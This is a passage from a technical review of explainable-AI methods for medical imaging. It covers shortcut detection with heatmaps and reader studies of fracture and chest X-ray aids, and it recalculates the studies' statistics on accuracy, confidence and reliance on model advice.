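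If every heatmap from a faulty model were 2% fainter in one corner, a classifier trained on labelled heatmaps from 140 models could learn that pattern. A doctor who sees unlabelled heatmaps from only one model would have no reason to measure the corner and no chance to learn what the faintness means, even though the heatmaps contain the same information.

The classifier learned from 70 models with the same planted mark as the faulty models in the test. A hospital would already need to know what the shortcut was to train such models. The experiment shows that the classifier could recognise new models with a familiar shortcut, but it does not show whether the classifier could recognise an unfamiliar one.

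A high score also does not prove that the heatmaps were faithful. Cardozo and colleagues built an artificial "ideal" heatmap that highlights the mark only where it should matter. It scored 49% on unmarked images from the other classes, as it should, because the faulty and sound models ought to have the same explanation for those images. Real IG heatmaps scored 59% to 69% on such images in dSprites and at least 98% in 3dshapes. The classifier must have picked up some difference between the models other than credit on the mark, perhaps a side effect of training on altered images.

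Their criticism of the earlier similarity measures is convincing. When they compared heatmaps made of pure noise, the cause-for-concern measure was 0.996, slightly higher than for the ideal heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated the similarity of two random images at less than 0.00023. The two teams evidently applied SSIM to very different images or with very different settings, so a label such as "weak" doesn't carry over from one study to another the way an accuracy of 50% does.

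### Examining heatmaps by the thousand

Since then, work on medical images has mostly tried to extract such information automatically. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that inspecting heatmaps by hand takes a lot of expert time. Software that combines many heatmaps may also reveal a pattern that is faint in each one.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reviews methods that search a dataset for unusual explanations, or for unusual patterns in a network's internal numbers, and extends them to four medical tasks, including the detection of an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. If 200 heatmaps all highlight the lower left corner, software can group them and show the group to a radiologist. She can then look for one shared pattern rather than find a single odd heatmap by chance, but she still has to decide whether the pattern is medically irrelevant. A shortcut that affects most of the images might not stand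 out as unusual.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a test for shortcuts that people can't see. To check whether a chest X-ray model uses signs of a patient's sex to detect fluid around the lungs, they compare three models: the suspect model, one trained on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. Software divides each heatmap into regions, ranks them by average credit, and combines the ranks across the test set. If the suspect model's ranking is similar to the sex predictor's, it may be using the same features.

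Some agreement is innocent, since both models may concentrate on the chest. One of the team's measures, a partial correlation, can allow for this. Suppose the suspect model's ranking correlates at 0.7 with the sex predictor's and at 0.6 with the balanced model's, and those two correlate with each other at 0.5. The agreement with the sex predictor that the balanced model doesn't account for is:

(0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 0.58

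Achara and colleagues report that their correlations were stable on chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of faces, and responded to how strongly the shortcut and the diagnosis were linked in the training data. The same approach could in principle test for a scanner shortcut, but the tester has to name the suspected attribute, have it recorded for each patient, and train two additional models. The result is a correlation between heatmaps, not a direct test of the score.

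Other researchers change the attribute and run the model again. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes classifiers trained to detect fluid around the lungs, with ten strengths of association between the diagnosis and the view from which the X-ray was taken. A second network then redrew each test image as if it had been taken from the other view. As the association grew stronger, the classifiers' AUC on the redrawn images fell towards chance, while their AUC on the original images declined more gradually. Testing only on the original images would therefore have understated how much the classifiers relied on the view. This method also requires researchers to suspect a particular attribute in advance, in this case the view.

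Two projects have tried to identify which shortcuts to suspect. In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023), a network generated synthetic chest X-rays to explain its predictions, and a radiologist with twelve years of experience looked in them for confounders such as catheters. Three radiologists then checked the original X-rays and found the same confounders in a large proportion of them. Synthetic images can evidently draw an expert's attention to a treatment device that often accompanies a disease, but finding the device in the original X-rays doesn't prove that a particular classifier depends on it.

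*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a language model for the first check for shortcuts in a chest X-ray network. The shortcut is the chest drain in patients already treated for a pneumothorax. Software breaks the network's internal numbers into 12,288 features and keeps the 120 that best separate images with a pneumothorax from those without. The language model then rates how likely each feature is to be a shortcut, without seeing any labels for drains. It was tested with two sets of instructions. One mentions tubes and drains, while the other only has the model judge whether a feature marks something that isn't itself evidence of the disease, which is closer to the position of an engineer who doesn't know which shortcut to look for.

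## Fracture readers shown heatmaps or similar cases

Several reader studies, in which clinicians read images with a given aid, resemble the conditions of a fracture clinic more closely than the planted-shortcut experiment, which used a dog-breed model. Most come from two research groups, one in Milan and one at Ulster University. Their heatmaps are class activation maps of the Grad-CAM type rather than Integrated Gradients (IG), so the results apply to IG only to the extent that readers respond to both kinds of heatmap in the same way.

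### Similar cases without a verdict

The Milan group had already found that its computed similarity matched doctors' judgement only moderately. In a further experiment, *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) gave similar cases to 16 orthopaedists (ten spine specialists and six residents), who each had to diagnose 18 spine X-rays. The group had selected these X-rays for *Let Me Think!*, an earlier study by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues of explanations meant to raise doubts about AI advice.

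Each reading had three steps:

1. The doctor decided whether the X-ray showed a fracture, and rated the case's difficulty and her own confidence.
2. The software displayed three similar X-rays with their confirmed diagnoses. Two had the diagnosis that the doctor had just given, and one had the opposite diagnosis.
3. The doctor gave a final diagnosis and rated her confidence again, along with the usefulness of the similar cases.

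The software gave no verdict or score. Cabitza and colleagues hoped that doctors who had to compare images would keep using their own judgement, whereas an answer from the software might tempt them to stop thinking.

The displayed labels always split two to one in favour of the doctor's first answer, so she learns nothing by counting them. For example, if she calls a broken vertebra normal, she sees two normal vertebrae and one broken one. The only good reason to change her mind is that her patient's X-ray looks more like the broken one.

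The 16 doctors made 288 decisions. They were right in 227 cases (78.8%) before they saw the similar X-rays and in 233 (80.9%) afterwards.

| First diagnosis | Final diagnosis | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 222 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 |

The study's statistical test gave p = 0.53, so chance alone would often produce a difference this large. However, that test treats the two percentages as if they came from different groups of doctors. Since the same doctors gave both answers, looking only at the 16 diagnoses they changed is more informative.

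If the similar cases made no difference to accuracy, each of the 16 changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error. The chance of 11 or more going in one particular direction would be 6,885/65,536, or about 0.105. Counting both directions doubles this to p ≈ 0.21, so a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would arise by chance about one time in five.

Even this calculation is somewhat generous, because it assumes the 16 changes are independent. One doctor who readily changes her mind may account for several of them, and one misleading neighbour may sway several doctors who read the same X-ray. The study also had no group that looked at each X-ray a second time without neighbours, so some of the corrections might have happened anyway.

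Most of the small gain came from readers withdrawing false alarms, which Cabitza and colleagues consider much less serious than missed fractures. The published sensitivity and specificity imply that half of the decisions, 144, concerned fractured spines. Among these, the number of fractures found rose from 130 to 131. Among the 144 decisions on normal spines, false alarms fell from 47 to 42.

### The case for a positive effect

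Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in accuracy isn't statistically significant, but conclude that the similar cases had a positive effect. They point out that corrections were more than twice as common as new errors and that total errors fell by 10%, from 61 to 55. Both statements are true of these 288 decisions, but the coin-toss calculation shows how easily another sample could differ.

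They also estimate that avoiding one error takes 50 decisions for all the doctors and 6 for the specialists. The figure of 50 is close to the raw count, a net gain of 6 correct diagnoses in 288, or one in 48. But the published rates imply that the specialists made 10 corrections and 2 new errors in 180 decisions, a net gain of 8, or one for every 22 or 23 decisions rather than every 6. The figure of 6 comes from a formula applied to a standardised effect size rather than from counting decisions.

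A third argument is based on the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct diagnosis with and without the aid. The paper describes the improvement as significant. But applying the standard formula to the counts in the table above gives an odds ratio of 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.76 to 1.71. This interval includes 1, the value that corresponds to no effect.

The experiment's 288 decisions were too few to confirm or rule out an effect as small as the one observed across all the doctors, so these results don't show that similar cases are useless. By the paper's estimate, confirming such an effect would take about 6,000 decisions.

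### Residents liked the aid more but gained less

The specialists and residents responded differently. The counts below follow from the paper's percentages if its "9%" for the residents' correction rate is a misprint for 0.9%.

| | Specialists | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 180 | 108 |
| Accuracy before similar cases | 76% | 83% |
| Corrections | 10 | 1 |
| New errors | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy after similar cases | 81% | 81% |

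On its own, the specialists' split of 10 to 2 would give p ≈ 0.04 in the same exact test. This is promising, but it is one of several subgroup comparisons, and the test again assumes that every decision is independent. The residents changed only four diagnoses, far too few to show that the aid harmed them.

Yet the residents rated the similar cases as significantly more useful than the specialists did. Across all the doctors, the average rating was 2.7 out of 4, and 62% of ratings were in the upper half of the scale. When confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell. A hospital that only asked its doctors whether they liked the display would have learned little about its effect on their diagnoses. One of the paper's recommendations suggests that less experienced readers may show the clearer improvement, but the counts show the opposite.

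Some cases show why neighbours can help or mislead. For two difficult X-rays, the search returned a fracture of the same upper front corner of the vertebra, which gave doctors a specific feature to look for. For another fractured spine, whose injury is hard to see on a plain X-ray, the most similar images were labelled normal, and a doctor who trusted the resemblance could have missed the fracture. For one normal spine, the closest image showed a fracture, and a doctor who trusted that match could have ordered an unnecessary scan.

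The software gave no prediction, so the experiment can't show whether neighbours help a doctor judge a model. It tested them as a small set of reference cases for the doctor's own diagnosis. Deciding whether to accept a classifier's score of 0.83 is a different task, and a doctor could be good at comparing vertebrae without being able to tell when the classifier is wrong. To test that, researchers would have to show doctors the classifier's predictions, including some wrong ones, and count how often the doctors accept correct and incorrect predictions.

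### Fine and coarse heatmaps on spine X-rays

In a companion study, the Milan group did show a verdict, but varied the heatmap. In *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) trained a network on vertebral images cropped from the X-rays of 151 trauma patients. They asked 16 spine surgeons and musculoskeletal radiologists to look for fractures in 18 images. The doctors saw the X-ray, the network's verdict and a Grad-CAM heatmap together, and could drag a slider to compare the plain image with the coloured one.

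The heatmaps differed in resolution and colour. Half of the images had a coarse heatmap, made from the network's last convolutional layer as usual, and the other half had a finer one, made from the layer before it. One group of doctors saw the usual colouring, which runs from red for important areas to blue for unimportant ones. The other group saw a single colour per image, red if the network predicted a fracture and blue if it didn't, with stronger colour for more important areas.

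| Comparison | Difference in accuracy, percentage points | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|
| Fine minus coarse, all decisions | 4.1 | 0.044 |
| Fine minus coarse, network predicts a fracture | 13.4 | 0.001 |
| Fine minus coarse, network predicts no fracture | −5.9 | 0.073 |
| Fine minus coarse, more experienced doctors | 6.9 | 0.037 |
| Fine minus coarse, less experienced doctors | 1.3 | 0.672 |
| Red-blue minus single colour, all decisions | 4.9 | 0.001 |
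| Red-blue minus single colour, less experienced doctors | 9.7 | 0.004 |

One example suggests how a fine heatmap could help. In a rare fracture that runs through the vertebra from front to back, the fine map marked a kink in the bone's front edge, which is a useful clue. The coarse map mainly coloured the bony projection at the back, which this type of fracture doesn't involve. Neither map showed the fracture line in the bone between the front edge and the projection.

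But the fine and coarse heatmaps appeared on different X-rays, nine of each, so the fine ones may have accompanied easier cases. Famiglini and colleagues checked this with the doctors' ratings of difficulty and found no significant difference between the two sets. The doctors could see the heatmaps when they gave those ratings, though, so the ratings don't measure how hard the X-rays were on their own. The difference of 13.4 points is especially uncertain because it depends only on the images that the network classified as fractured.

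The p-values also look too small. The analysis enlarged the 16 doctors' results to 100 by repeated sampling, which makes the experiment seem larger than it was. The overall difference is 4.1 points, but its published confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 5.9 and doesn't contain that difference. If each colour group had eight doctors, an ordinary t-test based on the published effect size would give p ≈ 0.06 for the colour comparison, not 0.001.

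In the colour comparison, doctors with red-blue heatmaps read the verdict in words, whereas those with single-colour heatmaps had to infer it from the colour. The missing text could explain the single-colour group's lower accuracy. The result is still useful to designers, because a physician had suggested the single-colour scheme as more intuitive and there was no sign that it helped.

Doctors tended to be more confident with the fine heatmaps, although the difference was clear only in the single-colour group. They found the network's support more useful when its prediction was correct. They may have noticed something wrong with the incorrect predictions, or just liked predictions that agreed with their own judgement. The study can compare heatmap designs, but it can't show that any of them improves on the prediction alone, because the paper doesn't report how often doctors accepted incorrect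 predictions or how accurate they were without a heatmap.

### Separate heatmaps for "fracture" and "no fracture"

One network can produce two opposing heatmaps for the same X-ray. It has separate outputs for "fracture" and "no fracture", and software can trace each output back to the areas that raised it. A doctor who sees both maps has to weigh them instead of receiving a verdict.

In *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*, Pe, Famiglini and colleagues (2024) compared ways of making such pairs. They used the Milan images and a network that classified 76.9% of the test images correctly. Four radiologists marked the fracture in each of 27 images, and the researchers merged their marks on each image into one region.

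| Heatmap from the single network | Share of the marked fracture region covered |
|---|---|
| "Fracture", coarse | 26.8% |
| "No fracture", coarse | 13.2% |
| "Fracture", fine | 4.7% |
| "No fracture", fine | 2.5% |

The "fracture" maps covered more of the marked region than their opposites, but they missed most of it. The fine map covered much less than the coarse one, although Famiglini and colleagues had found higher accuracy with fine maps. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a small patch on the right landmark could help a doctor while covering little of the fracture. The marks are also a weak standard, because the radiologists' agreement had a kappa of 0.025, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

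Pe and colleagues got better overlap, 31.5% for the coarse "fracture" map, by training extra networks to reproduce the original heatmaps. The higher overlap doesn't make the new maps more faithful, since the extra networks don't produce the fracture score. Pe and colleagues also noticed that the coloured area in the coarse maps varied with the classifier's confidence, so a doctor might guess the hidden prediction by checking which map has more colour.

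In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2025) asked 16 spine surgeons and radiologists to diagnose 18 particularly difficult X-rays, first alone and then with two opposing heatmaps. Experienced doctors became significantly more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045). Confidence also rose, particularly for complex diagnoses (p = 0.034). Less experienced doctors benefited less, and the researchers suggest that weighing two maps may have demanded too much of them.

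The abstract reports an overall increase in accuracy of 0.24, but gives neither a unit nor the accuracy before and after. The figure could mean 24 percentage points, which would be more than ten times the gain from similar cases, or it could be a standardised effect size, in which case the gain could be much smaller. The p-value of 0.045 is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold and applies to one subgroup of a group of 16.

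The researchers propose showing doctors the maps without the network's verdict to reduce overreliance, which means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. The idea is reasonable, because doctors can't blindly accept a verdict they never see. But comparing doctors' answers before and after they see the maps doesn't measure overreliance. Measuring it would require a second group of doctors who see the verdict, and a count of how often each group makes the same mistakes as the network.

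### Radiographers shown a heatmap and then a verdict

The Ulster group worked with radiographers, who take X-rays and in Britain often give a first opinion on them. For *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant received three examinations at random from a set of 21, all from an Australian hospital. Each examination contained two or more X-rays of an arm or hand.

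Participants first judged each X-ray unaided, then judged it again with a Grad-CAM heatmap. After the last X-ray, they learned whether the network had found anything abnormal in the examination, along with its percentage confidence, and gave a final answer.

The network had performed well on test images from the same collection as its training images, but it was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations (57.1%). Nine showed an abnormality, so a program that always answered "normal" would also have been right on 12. With so few examinations, the network's true accuracy on the hospital's images could plausibly be from about 37% to 76%.

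The table gives participants' average accuracy at each stage.

| | Unaided | After the heatmap | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Students, network right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, network wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, network right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers, network wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

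One reason such a poor network could raise accuracy is that it tended to be right where the participants were wrong. Before they saw any AI output, participants averaged 49.2% on the examinations that the network got right and 62.3% on those it got wrong, so its correct verdicts could help them fix many errors.

Some of the rise from 52.8% to 60.6% may also have come from seeing more views rather than from the network. Each earlier answer concerned one X-ray, but participants gave their final answer on the whole examination after seeing every view, and a fracture that is invisible from the front may be obvious from the side. Rainey and colleagues asked for a diagnosis after all the views and before the verdict, but left those answers out of the analysis. They partly acknowledge the possible effect of the extra views when they discuss the timing of the verdict.

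When the network was wrong, accuracy fell between the unaided reading and the final answer, by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.3 among radiographers. Extra views can't easily explain this. Overreliance would produce this pattern, and the larger drop among students fits earlier research on inexperienced users. However, the study reports significant changes across the three stages only for examinations that the network got right and for those with an abnormality, so the drops may be partly due to chance.

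The heatmap result was clearest for abnormal examinations, where accuracy in the statistical comparison fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap (p = 0.015), then rose to 72.4% after the verdict. The extra views don't affect the heatmap comparison, because both answers concerned a single X-ray. Participants who had correctly seen a fracture might have doubted it when the colour appeared elsewhere. They also saw the heatmap before the verdict, so they couldn't know whether the coloured area had led the network towards "abnormal" or "normal".

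The averages Rainey and colleagues report contain exceptions to their statement that the heatmap reduced accuracy on all occasions. For example, radiographers were slightly more accurate with the heatmap when the network was right. Everyone saw the heatmap before the network's verdict, so the study can't show whether adding a heatmap to a verdict makes people more or less likely to accept it.

The setting probably made the task harder than usual, since participants used their own devices and 43% used a phone. Nearly a quarter were first-year students. Unaided accuracy was about 52%, close to guessing, so the effects may not be the same size for experienced staff at proper workstations.

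### Changing one's mind and trusting the network

Students reported changing their minds more often than radiographers did, both after the heatmap (23.5% of cases versus 14.3%) and after the verdict (32.7% versus 19.3%). By the end of the study, average trust on a scale from 0 to 5 had fallen from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers.

Lower trust was a sensible response to this network, but it was a general impression, and the study doesn't show that participants could tell which verdicts to reject. Students' accuracy still fell when the verdict was wrong. The final averages also exclude 16 of the 94 participants, who gave no rating at the end and may have had different opinions.

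More experienced readers were much harder to sway. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) tested 12 reporting radiographers, who have extra training to write diagnoses. Each read 18 examinations from a set of 30. In 216 responses, they said twice that they would change their diagnosis because of the AI, and about 35 times that they might.

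When these readers had seen an abnormality, they agreed fully with the heatmap's location in 22.2% of cases, partly in 31.9% and not at all in 45.8%. Yet their majority diagnosis matched the network's in 26 of the 30 examinations. A network's diagnosis can therefore match that of experts even when its heatmap highlights a location they consider wrong.

Trust correlated more strongly with agreement about the heatmap (rank correlation 0.58) than with agreement about the verdict (0.37). The heatmap correlation comes from 645 ratings by only 12 people, so it is less certain than the number of ratings suggests. Even so, it suggests that a badly placed heatmap could make experts distrust a correct verdict, which is a risk for hospitals.

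The study can't show whether their distrust was justified. Rainey and colleagues had no established diagnoses for these images, so they treated the readers' majority opinion as the truth. If most readers had missed a fracture that the network found, they would have counted the network as wrong.

A smaller experiment in the same series gives slight evidence of unjustified distrust. McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, asked 14 radiographers to read five examinations with AI feedback, then to read them again with a checklist meant to prevent both errors and overreliance. The paper reports 57.1% agreement between the network and the true diagnosis on clinical images, but the researchers showed only examinations that the network got right.

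Three radiographers made more errors with the checklist and none made fewer. The average score fell from 73% to 67%, although the difference wasn't significant. The AI's diagnosis was correct in all five examinations, but when asked about the AI, one participant mentioned errors in its diagnosis and another wrote that they "couldn't trust AI". Because the AI made no errors, McLaughlin and colleagues could not test whether the checklist helps readers catch them.

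### Accuracy, confidence and the detection of model errors

The studies measured different things, so a good result in one doesn't confirm a good result in another.

| Study | Did readers see a verdict? | Accuracy | Confidence, usefulness or trust | Results split by whether the network was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabitza and colleagues, similar cases | No | Before and after | Confidence, usefulness | No |
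| Famiglini and colleagues, heatmap designs | Yes, from the start | Between designs | Confidence, usefulness | Usefulness only |
| Cabitza and colleagues, opposing heatmaps | No | Before and after | Confidence | No |
| Rainey and colleagues, reporting radiographers | Yes, after the heatmap | Not measured | Trust | No |
| Rainey and colleagues, students and radiographers | Yes, after the heatmap | At three stages | Trust | Accuracy |

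Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) define appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. Higher overall accuracy or confidence isn't enough to show appropriate reliance, because readers could become more accurate by accepting all of a good network's advice, and they can become more confident in a wrong answer.

The 2025 radiographer study allows a rough estimate of appropriate reliance. There were only two possible answers, so a participant who was right when the network was wrong disagreed with its prediction. The figures below are the shares of answers that matched the network's prediction, including answers participants gave before seeing it.

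| Stage | Matched a correct verdict | Matched a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 49.2% | 37.7% |
| After the heatmap | 49.2% | 41.2% |
| After the verdict | 62.6% | 42.5% |

Between the unaided reading and the final answer, participants' agreement with correct verdicts rose by 13.4 percentage points and their agreement with wrong ones by 4.8. They were therefore somewhat selective, although the extra views may have helped them. They were not selective after seeing the heatmap alone, when they matched correct verdicts no more often than before and wrong ones slightly more often.

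A direct test would show groups of readers the same X-rays with the model's verdict alone, with a heatmap added, or with similar cases added. It would include enough wrong verdicts to measure how often each group accepts them. An experiment with 220 physicians compared heatmaps and similar images in this more direct way, but on chest X-rays.

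## Heatmaps and similar images compared in the same experiment

The 220 physicians in the chest X-ray trial were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each read eight cases online in 2022. For each case, the doctor read a short clinical history, opened the X-ray in a working viewer, and then saw advice from an assistant called ChestAId. The doctor could accept, edit or discard the advice before giving a diagnosis.

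ChestAId was a simulation. Radiologists had written its advice in advance, so the experimenters could control when it was wrong. Each doctor saw six cases with correct advice and two with wrong advice. The experimenters randomly assigned each doctor one type of explanation for every case. One group saw a box around the region that had supposedly led to the advice. The other saw another patient's X-ray, a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, with text saying the assistant had found the two images similar.

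### Boxes and comparison images on chest X-rays

| Advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Box | 541 of 583 | 92.8% | 90.4% to 94.6% |
| Correct | Comparison image | 617 of 723 | 85.3% | 82.6% to 87.7% |
| Wrong | Box | 45 of 191 | 23.6% | 18.1% to 30.1% |
| Wrong | Comparison image | 62 of 238 | 26.1% | 20.9% to 32.0% |

The intervals here are calculated from the counts and are slightly too narrow, because they treat each doctor's eight readings as independent. The published standard errors, between 0.62 and 1.06 percentage points, are too small. They match a calculation that divides by all 1,735 readings in every row instead of the number of readings in that row.

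With correct advice, the box group was 7.5 points more accurate (p < 0.001, adjusted for multiple comparisons). With wrong advice, it was 2.5 points less accurate (p = 0.39). Both p-values come from the trial's statistical model, which allows for repeated readings by the same doctor. For that second difference, the counts are compatible with boxes being anywhere from 11 points worse to 6 points better, so the trial doesn't show which explanation better protects doctors from wrong advice. Experiments with deliberately biased models address that question more directly.

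About three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong when the advice was wrong, whichever explanation the doctors saw. The trial can't show how many of these errors would have happened anyway, because it had no group without advice. It also had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either explanation is better than none.

One of the eight X-rays showed a broken rib. With correct advice, 64% of the doctors who saw a box diagnosed the fracture, compared with 46% of those who saw a comparison image. This was the largest gap among the eight cases with correct advice. A plausible explanation is that rib fractures are easy to overlook, and a box marks where to look on the patient's own X-ray, while a comparison image only shows what such a fracture looks like in someone else.

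Doctors also spent less time on the advice when it came with a box, about 19 seconds compared with 23. The researchers divided agreement by time to get a measure they call simple trust. It was higher with boxes even when the advice was wrong, and they warn that boxes may encourage overreliance. But a display that takes less time to look at can raise this measure without making anyone agree more often, so the higher score is weaker evidence of overreliance than it seems.

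The doctors' accuracy differed significantly between the two explanations, but their ratings of how useful the advice was did not. Ratings had been an equally poor guide to accuracy among the orthopaedists shown similar cases.

The advantage of boxes also seemed to depend on expertise. It appeared among non-radiologists only when ChestAId's stated confidence was 80% or more, and among radiologists only when it was below 80%. But the experimenters had drawn tighter boxes and chosen more typical comparison images for the high-confidence advice, so the stated percentage may not explain this pattern.

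Three radiologists prepared both the boxes and the comparison images, so the boxes were not IG output and the comparison images were not nearest neighbours in any network's embedding. The trial tests the form of an explanation, but it can't test whether an explanation is faithful to a model, because there was no model. Its boxes most resemble those of commercial fracture software.

### Real explanations of photographs and dog breeds

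The closest comparison using explanations computed from a working classifier was done with photographs. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked people without special training to accept or reject a network's label for a picture. In one experiment, 161 people judged labels for everyday photographs from 1,000 categories, and in the other, 159 people judged labels for photographs of dogs from 120 breeds.

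Everyone saw the picture, the label and the network's confidence. One group saw nothing else, and each of the other groups saw one kind of explanation:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the score for the label;
- a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture and never consults the classifier;
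- the three nearest neighbours by embedding, all from the category that the network had predicted.

Nguyen and colleagues also considered IG but dropped it after a pilot because its heatmaps were too noisy to be useful. They cite an earlier experiment by Chu and colleagues in which IG heatmaps didn't significantly improve people's guesses of age from photographs of faces.

A third of the pictures had a correct label, a third had a wrong one, and a third were adversarial, meaning the experimenters had altered them slightly to make the network mislabel them. The table shows how often participants made the right decision. The adversarial columns are calculated from the published averages for all pictures and for unaltered ones.

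| Shown with the label | Photographs, unaltered | Photographs, adversarial | Dogs, unaltered | Dogs, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 73.2% | 71% | 58.3% | 68% |
| Grad-CAM | 73.9% | 70% | 58.5% | 65% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.4% | 75% | 55.7% | 59% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.3% | 72% | 58.9% | 67% |
| Three neighbours | 76.6% | 75% | 56.7% | 58% |

Showing people three nearest neighbours worked best on everyday photographs. Across unaltered and adversarial pictures, the group shown neighbours averaged 76.1%, significantly more than the Grad-CAM group's 72.6%. Its lead over the group shown only the model's confidence (72.4%) is of borderline significance, with p ≈ 0.05 in an ordinary t-test on the published averages.

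On dog pictures, participants who saw nearest neighbours were significantly less accurate overall than those who saw only the confidence score. The difference was largest on adversarial pictures, where the right answer was always to reject the label. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more than any dog group's overall average.

The examples suggest why neighbours helped in one experiment and misled in the other. When the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacked, so participants could see the mistake. When it labelled an Eskimo dog as a malamute, the nearest malamutes looked almost the same as the dog and seemed to confirm the label. Telling a wrist X-ray with a hairline crack from one without is more like telling the two dogs apart than the two birds.

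In both experiments, participants did about as well with the conspicuous-object heatmaps, which ignore the classifier, as with Grad-CAM. There is therefore no sign that Grad-CAM's effect on participants, good or bad, came from information about the network. On unaltered dog pictures, participants caught the most errors with the conspicuous-object heatmaps, 46% compared with 39% for Grad-CAM. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to poor heatmaps, which made participants reject more labels, including correct ones.

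Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the test with everyday photographs. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.7% and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. The difference is in the same direction as the main result, but with so few people a t-test gives p ≈ 0.09. The researchers were experts in networks rather than in the objects they had to identify, so they are poor substitutes for radiologists.

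### The effect of a realistic error rate

Two thirds of the labels in these experiments were wrong, far more than in normal use. Nguyen and colleagues therefore reweighted the unaltered pictures to match how often each kind occurs in the original collections. For everyday photographs, the estimated accuracy was 84.8% with confidence alone and 88.8% with the best heatmap. Nearest neighbours also raised it by about 4 percentage points over confidence alone, so their advantage over heatmaps nearly disappeared.

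For dogs, the reweighting moved neighbours from one of the worst displays to the best. Participants who saw neighbours had an estimated accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a simple rule that accepts every label with a confidence of at least 0.50. The reweighting helped them because they accepted 97% of the correct labels that the network had given with high confidence, compared with 87% in the confidence-only group, and such labels make up about 70% of the realistic mix. They were worse at spotting mistakes on unaltered dog pictures, where they rejected 33% of the wrong labels and the confidence-only group rejected 42%.

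### Why overlap scores predicted the benefit poorly

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether three localisation scores predicted participants' accuracy. The first is whether the heatmap's strongest point lies inside a box people drew around the object. The second is the area shared by the heatmap and the box, divided by the total area they cover. The third is whether a box around the heatmap and the drawn box share more than half of the total area they cover.

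The correlations with accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for the other combinations of method and dataset.

The main reason is that participants could already see the object. They needed to know whether it was a malamute or an Eskimo dog, and a heatmap that covers the dog perfectly doesn't help them tell. Grad-CAM often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong. Participants also made many correct decisions with heatmaps that missed the object.

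The test may account for part of the weak correlation. It used only correctly labelled pictures, so it couldn't show any benefit in catching errors. Only about two people judged each picture with each method, so each picture's accuracy was often 0%, 50% or 100%. Such coarse data weaken any correlation. Overlap may also matter more for fractures, where finding the lesion is part of the task, as the broken rib suggests.

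### Neighbours from rival classes

The same research group then looked for displays that would make nearest neighbours less misleading. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built classifiers that compare small patches of two pictures and mark the five best-matching pairs. A user might see the patient's X-ray beside a stored one, with lines showing which parts the software matched. They tested the idea on everyday photographs and on 200 bird species, with about 60 people per display.

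In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed people the nearest bird from each of the five most probable species, instead of five birds from the predicted species. Sixty people took part. The table combines the bird results from both studies, and the 96% follows from the published averages.

| Study and display | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no explanation | 90% | 41% |
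| 2022, neighbours from the predicted species | 96% | 33% |
| 2022, neighbours with matched patches | 86% | 53% |
| 2023, neighbours from the predicted species | 91% | 22% |
| 2023, neighbours from five species | 80% | 49% |

In both studies, people who saw neighbours only from the predicted species accepted most of the classifier's errors. The 2022 groups worked with different classifiers and saw different pictures, so differences between them may come partly from the cases. The cleanest comparison is between people who saw the same neighbours with and without the marked patches. On birds, the marks raised overall accuracy from 65.7% to 69.7%, a significant difference. On everyday photographs, they made no significant difference, and the group that saw no explanation did best.

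The 2023 display raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 64.6%, but about half of the labels in that test were wrong. The classifier is right 88.6% of the time on the full collection. At that rate, people who see only the predicted species would make the right decision in about 83% of cases:

(0.886 × 91.0%) + (0.114 × 22.3%) ≈ 83%

The same calculation gives 76% for the group shown neighbours from five species. Their extra doubts would fall on more correct labels than wrong ones unless at least 29% of the labels were wrong. Someone who accepted every label would do better than either group, at 88.6%.

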